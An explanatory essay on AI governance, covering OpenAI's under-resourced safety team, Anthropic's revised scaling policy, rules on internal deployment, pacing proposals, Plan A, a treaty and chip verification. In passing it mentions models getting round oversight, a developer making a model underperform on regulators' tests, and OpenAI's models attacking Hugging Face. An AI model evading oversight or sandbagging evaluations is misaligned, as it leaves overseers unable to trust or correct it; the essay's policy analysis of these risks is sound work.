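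In practice the team competed for chips in the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. The team could ask for more between reviews, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused. Jan Leike, who resigned in May 2024, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team of about 25 people, less than a year after the announcement, and moved the remaining members to other work.

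The evidence that the team was short of chips is strong, since Leike said so publicly and several anonymous sources agreed. How much computing power the team received is less certain. *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, daily.dev's summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts its share at 1% to 2% of the company's total. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

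The team's access to chips also depended on who argued for it. Kahn's sources said Ilya Sutskever, the team's co-leader, was the only member with enough influence to win those arguments. In November 2023 Sutskever and other board members dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but the staff rebelled and Altman returned. Most of the sources said the shortage then got worse, though one said it had existed from the beginning. The episode also shows the risk of relying on a board, because OpenAI's directors had the formal power to remove the chief executive but could not make the decision last once the staff opposed it.

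Employees who noticed the broken promise had reasons to keep quiet. Departing staff had to sign an agreement not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and was changing the agreement. A role restriction would need whistleblower protection from the start, because a safety researcher is likely to notice that promised chips are missing long before an auditor does.

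### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards required at each level of dangerous capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unilateral commitment.

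Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons, and argued that they were a problem in combination:

- The capability levels were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. But longer studies did not clearly show that the risk was high, and stronger models were available by the time those studies ended.
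- Governments had acted slowly, and politicians had come to care more about competitiveness and growth than about safety.
- Some of the safeguards for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve. A RAND report, for example, found that no one could yet secure a model's weights against the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably require government help.

An executive gave TIME a more direct explanation, saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

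The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now publishes a safety roadmap with nonbinding goals and grades its own progress. It also publishes risk reports every three to six months, which outside experts must review in some circumstances. Outsiders now get more information, but Anthropic no longer promises that a particular result would lead to a pause.

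Two of Anthropic's reasons apply less to a role restriction than to a pause. If the rule covered every model more capable than the company's best public one, the company would not have to prove that a model had crossed a danger threshold. It also would not need a government's help to keep its pretraining team from using the model. The competitive reason still applies in full, because a company that kept its most capable model out of capability work would give up the same advantage as it would by pausing.

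Anthropic may still hold back voluntarily. Its spokesperson told Mills that the company might slow down "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Such decisions are better evidence than a promise, but outsiders cannot tell from them what the company will do next time. By 26 May 2026 Anthropic had issued three further versions of its policy. Frequent revision can improve a policy, but a rule that a company can rewrite in a month is a weak guarantee.

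### Whether companies will use AI labour as they use human labour

Michael Dickens, who writes about AI safety, expects companies to break their promises about automated alignment research because most of their human researchers work on capabilities. He suggests that if a company believed most of its human-level AI systems should work on alignment, it would make sense to put most of its human researchers on alignment too. He predicts that companies will instead divide AI labour as they divide human labour, with a small minority on safety.

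A company might answer that today's models are still far from dangerous and that it will change course when they get close. Dickens accepts that a perfectly altruistic company might do this, but sees little reason to expect it of real ones. When the first company has human-level AI, its nearest rival will be at most a few months behind, so its managers will have the same excuse they have now. Dickens would find the promise more believable if companies already put safety ahead of capabilities.

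Ryan Greenblatt was replying to Dickens when he argued, as described earlier, that a constant 5% might be enough. If Greenblatt is right, Dickens could be correct about what companies will do but too pessimistic about the result. Even then, a company that promised a large share and delivered a small one would still be at fault.

A company can also reassign AI systems more easily than people. It cannot turn a chip designer into an alignment researcher by changing an instruction, so its present mix of staff may reflect whom it could hire as well as what it values. It can move 500 copies of a model from pretraining to safety research in minutes, but managers can move them back just as quickly, perhaps in the week before a rival's release.

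The record so far mostly supports Dickens. OpenAI's leaders refused to give the safety team chips, even though chips are far easier to reassign than people. The limits on Astra and Anthropic's delay for security show that companies sometimes make sacrifices for safety, but the company didn't promise in either case to move the labour to safety research. A company could answer Dickens by publishing how much of each new internal model's work went to safety in the first three months.

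### What the law requires

Most AI regulation takes effect when a company releases a system, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). Some newer rules also deal with internal use. The main ones are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, whose text is nearly the same, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Delaney and colleagues set out what they require:

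| Subject | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to assess | Catastrophic risks from internal use, including a model getting round oversight | Systemic risks, including those from a model's ability to automate AI research |
| Decision to use a model | Review the safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company | Justify in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable |
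| Regular reporting | Report on internal-use risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Tell the EU's AI Office how the company uses the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models |
| Serious incidents | Under SB 53, report within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

None of these duties requires a company to use a model for safety research or to reserve computing power for it. A company could use its best model entirely for capability research and still comply, provided that it assessed, managed and reported the risks. The EU code binds only the companies that sign it. The EU's AI Act, on which the code is based, is not explicit about whether its duties cover internal use.

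The two state laws set no minimum standard for a company's safety plan, but they require the company to follow the plan it publishes. If a company wrote a role restriction into that plan, violating the restriction could break the law as well as a promise. OpenAI made its 20% pledge before these laws existed. The protection would be limited, since a company might amend the plan before dropping the restriction. It might also depend on which document contains the promise. Anthropic says it meets these legal requirements through documents that include a separate compliance framework, so a goal in its safety roadmap might not have the same legal force.

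The reports could also help enforce a restriction. The EU code already calls for companies to describe how they use one model to develop others, and a regulator could ask them to separate safety from capability research in that description. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies give regulators the number of people at each access level and details of logging and monitoring. They would keep this information in a confidential annex, because it could show a malicious employee how to avoid detection. The regulator would still have to check a company's figures against the company's records.

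Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a rule that would go further. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. It could presumably still use the model for other work, including safety research that did not contribute to a successor. Patel wants to add a requirement that the model be publicly available throughout that period. A company that never released a model could then never use it to build the next one, which would remove much of the advantage of keeping its best models secret.

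## Keeping to the restriction while rivals compete

Even if a company holds its own staff to a role restriction, a rival may overtake it. By using its best model only for safety research, the company gives up the income from selling that model and the model's help in building the next one. A competitor that kept both may then create the danger the company fears. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that many leading developers think progress may soon have to slow down, but that no company can slow down alone without falling behind.

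### How long one company can hold back

Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about eight months, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. A company with a lead of that size would lose it in eight months if it stopped all capability research, or in 16 months if it continued at half its rival's pace. If the rival were only two months behind, the lead would last two months if the company stopped and four if it continued at half pace.

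Falling behind may also make a company less willing to keep its own rule. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while racing a rival. Their choices were related to the rival's behaviour, their own position and how the first round had gone. The evidence is tentative because the race was short and simple and the researchers had not planned these analyses in advance. The experiment also dealt mainly with risks to the player who took them, whereas a company that builds a dangerous system endangers everyone.

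Restraint by one company is most useful when that company has a long lead, because it can spend the extra months on safety and still be first to build the next system. A safety-only rule might also lengthen the lead a little. Chinese companies train models on the outputs of American ones, and IFP cites an industry estimate that preventing this could add about seven months to the US lead. If only a company's safety team may use a model, rivals can't train on its outputs. But they could still train on the outputs of other companies' models, so one company's rule would add only part of those seven months.

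A company with a short lead can still help if others adopt its results, as they did with RLHF. But a rival that is rushing has little reason to adopt a method that makes its model slower or more expensive. Restraint can also persuade governments, because a company that gives up income shows that it believes its own warnings.

None of this helps much if the company is two months ahead of several rivals that doubt the danger, its safety methods are expensive, and no government is ready to act. By keeping to the restriction, it would gain two months of safety research and then lose much of its influence over how others build AI. Drawing on an economic paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Clark (2026) concludes in *Import AI 468* that companies in this position would have to share information about their progress if they wanted to slow down together. They would also need tools to check that the information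 was accurate and that the others were really slowing down.

### The July letter and the Institute for Progress

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,324 signatures within days, according to Willison. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division among the signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

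The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI systems are used to build more capable ones. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

The letter's signatories disagreed about what to do with that option. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes comments some of them added. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. The letter is therefore good evidence that people inside the companies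 see the competition problem, but not that they would accept any particular rule.

IFP has turned the request into a more specific proposal. The government would first identify the kinds of automated AI research that could cause severe harm and set a risk threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety research, to measures that help society withstand AI-driven attacks, or to serving customers and developing new applications. IFP writes that AI might improve much faster than it does today even under pacing.

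The basic proposal is weaker than safety-first use. If a company has 600 copies of a model doing capability research when it crosses a threshold, the company could comply by assigning all 600 to customers and none to safety research. To prevent that, the government could require that a share be reserved for safety research, and IFP lists the balance between capability and safety research among the subjects that official guidelines should cover.

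The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, would write the guidelines after consulting companies and outside experts. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it place staff inside AI companies. Nobody has set the thresholds yet, and crossing one would only lead the government to consider moving resources. IFP does not argue that moving them is justified today.

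IFP thinks the threat of legal action may be enough to enforce such limits within the United States without new technology. But domestic limits could put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones. An international agreement made now would probably require large-scale inspections or closing data centres, because less intrusive ways of detecting cheating are not ready.

### Plan A: a deal between the United States and China

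Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. It describes in detail what the group thinks governments should do, and is not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to prevent a rapid intelligence explosion, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a plan in which companies would keep training and selling models, but only up to a capability limit that both countries raised together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at systems about as good as the best human experts. Huge numbers of these systems would then spend about ten years on alignment research in closely guarded data centres, where AI systems from other companies and countries would watch them. Others would do ordinary jobs, so the plan would not restrict the systems to safety research.

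Plan A also includes almost the reverse restriction, under which the public could use AI for nearly everything except AI research. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critical essay, quotes the scenario as saying that publicly released systems "should be bad at AI research". AI-assisted AI research would stay in the monitored centres. Developers would then have to find a way to remove research skill from a model without damaging its other abilities.

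80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes another of Kokotajlo's suggestions, a simpler early measure that would require companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving at most 20% for research and development. An economic model mentioned earlier assumes that a developer now spends 50% on capability research and 5% on safety. If the developer kept safety at 5% under the new limit, capabilities would get 15%, and safety's share of all research would rise from 9% to 25%. If it cut both proportionally, safety would get less than 2% of the computing power. The limit would slow capability research in either case, but it would protect safety research only if the company also reserved a share for it.

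Each country would regulate its own companies. Training centres would publish their research activity, including training methods, so that other countries could see what those companies were doing. Centres that serve customers would stay private. *Total research transparency would be nice* quotes the authors on what happens if one country objects to another's research: "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it."

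The critical essay argues that this leaves out the most important part of a deal, a procedure for settling disputes. For example, American researchers might say an experiment will make models more honest, while China says it is capability research. In the scenario, countries with more bargaining power have more influence over what to ban, so the two presidents may threaten each other until one gives way. One of the scenario's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design, but that even a loose arrangement would improve on the present race.

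To prevent cheating, the two countries would control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side could inspect. Most AI chips are already in enormous data centres, and sales records would help trace the rest. The group estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of them. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* adds that software in the data centres would eventually let either country halt the chips.

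The authors also want to prevent a broken deal from leading to a faster race than before. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, near China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, neither country could easily defend its new computers, so each would destroy them before the other could seize them. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, one author reports a colleague's estimate of a 50% chance that an international slowdown breaks down or gets significantly worse within ten years, or about 7% a year if the risk is constant. The author puts the risk that a secret project overtakes the deal at about 20%.

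Publishing research would have mixed effects on safety work. Companies would gain less from a better training method, because competitors could copy it, but they would also gain less from a better safety method. The author therefore suggests large public subsidies for alignment research. Publication would also help secret projects, which the author estimates could use 38% of the progress in capabilities. The strictest form of secrecy would reduce this estimate to 7%, but the wider world would learn almost nothing about whether the systems were safe.

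Critics also doubt that both countries would agree. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the same terms that would make the deal hardest for Washington to accept. A deal that preserved the American lead would instead be hard for China to accept. Friedman adds that China may not believe an eight-month gap is dangerous enough to justify such intrusive inspections. Kokotajlo's group puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at only 5% to 20%.

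### A treaty that stops dangerous research

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose a stricter arrangement. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and ban research that could lead to superintelligence too early. People could keep using current AI applications. Safety researchers could presumably use today's models as assistants, but they would not get the much more capable helpers that Plan A depends on. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's view that such helpers would be too dangerous to build.

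Members would track AI chips and gather them in declared data centres, where inspectors could monitor their use. An unmonitored site would be limited to the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half its theoretical speed, such a site would need nearly 2,000 years to repeat one of the largest training runs of 2025. It could still run small experiments, such as the half-hour training runs in Anthropic's August 2026 trial.

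A limit on chips alone would weaken as training methods improved. IFP estimates that training efficiency may be rising at least tenfold a year. At that rate, 16 chips could do the work three years from now that 16,000 can do today. At the slower rate Carlsmith uses, they would match about 360. This is a strong reason to restrict research as well as hardware, though governments can detect a data centre far more easily than a few researchers with a new idea.

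In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter wanted to go further and make it a crime to spread advanced AI research. Another asked how the deal would survive if both governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, since each could then run it in secret. Kokotajlo objected that limits on what researchers may say would also make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems are safe.

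The three schemes compare as follows:

| Scheme | What AI may still do | Who decides | How others would detect cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP's pacing | Anything below the thresholds; above them, the government encourages a move to safety work or wider use | CAISI writes the guidelines, and US political leaders decide whether to act | Legal enforcement at home; abroad, inspections until better tools exist |
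| Plan A | Ordinary work for customers, and AI research in monitored centres up to a shared limit | National regulators, then bargaining between countries | Chip tracking, inspected data centres and published research |
| MIRI's treaty | Current applications, but no large training runs or dangerous research | A coalition led by the United States and China | Chip tracking and monitoring of declared data centres |

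### Counting chips and inspecting work

All three schemes depend on chips because chips are fairly easy to count. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. But an inspector can't tell from a chip's location what it is being used for.

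Suppose two teams each retrain the same model for six hours on 500 chips. One uses examples that reward honesty, and the other uses harder programming problems. The chips, the electricity use and much of the code could be identical. To tell the two jobs apart, an inspector would have to examine the training data and how the model earns rewards, which are among the things a company most wants to keep secret.

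IFP describes four ways to check how people use computing power without revealing all of this information. Each could help to enforce a limit on training, but a role restriction would need more:

| Technique | What an inspector could learn | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Meters that record power use and similar signals | Roughly what kind of work the chips are doing, such as training a model or serving customers | What the model is learning |
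| Secure mechanisms inside chips | Whether certain claims about how the chips ran are true | Whether permitted code serves safety or capability research |
| Repeating a small sample of the work | Whether the chips did the work their owner declared | Why the owner wanted it |
| A trusted AI inspector that reads the records, reports only whether there was a breach, then wipes its memory | Whether the code and data fit the stated project | Whether its judgement is right, and how people will use the results |

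The AI inspector comes closest to what a role restriction needs, because it could read details that a company would not show a rival. But it would have as much trouble as a topic filter telling the two kinds of research apart, and both countries would have to trust it.

None of these techniques is mature. IFP reports that, even by an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on verification technology, and that most of the promising ideas have not become working prototypes. Plan A's supporters think the monitoring equipment it requires could be ready in one to two years. According to 80,000 Hours, they estimate that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and raise the cost of each new data centre by 0.1% to 1%. The plan can use simpler equipment partly because companies would publish their research, but people would still have to judge what the research was for.

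IFP wants government and industry to build test clusters and a fully verifiable data centre. It also suggests a contest in which teams make mock agreements, then win prizes for breaking them undetected or for proving that another team cheated. To test a restriction to safety research, the organisers could reward teams for passing off capability research as safety work.

IFP warns that without better tools, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing, because inspectors who cannot identify dangerous work have to restrict all of it. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* tries to estimate how much this matters. It gives a 95% chance of a very good future if countries carry out Plan A well for ten years, and 20% with no slowdown. The chance is 50% if countries only cap computing power for ten years, with no exception for safety research because nobody can tell it from capability research.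 These are personal guesses, and the gap between 95% and 50% also reflects other advantages of Plan A. Kokotajlo is less optimistic and puts the risk of total catastrophe even under Plan A at roughly 15%. Still, the estimates suggest that a crude limit could be worth having while people develop a better one.

### The SAFE AI Act draft

US lawmakers are considering a way to slow development that does not require anyone to classify experiments. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act announced their plans on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the act's discussion draft with two other bills before Congress. None of the three is law, but all would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models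 and block dangerous ones.

The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The evaluators could see how a company uses a model before release, which outside auditors have rarely been able to do. Because the growth limit would apply to the models a company produces, the company could run any project as long as its next model stayed within the limit, and the regulator would not have to decide whether each experiment was safety research.

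A company might still evade such a limit by making a model perform badly on the regulator's tests, or by saving up better training methods and using them all at once when the limit ended. Evaluators inside the company would be more likely to notice either. The company could also spend very little on safety under the limit, although the draft would give it a reason to spend more by making developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have faced a claim after its models attacked Hugging Face.

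An American law would not bind Chinese developers, but Kokotajlo thinks the United States should still regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. If he is right, a US law could gain more time than the eight-month lead suggests, but Chinese companies could still catch up.

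Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has separately given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The SAFE AI Act would take much longer, because most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. Even if that happened in January 2027, the measures would start in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.
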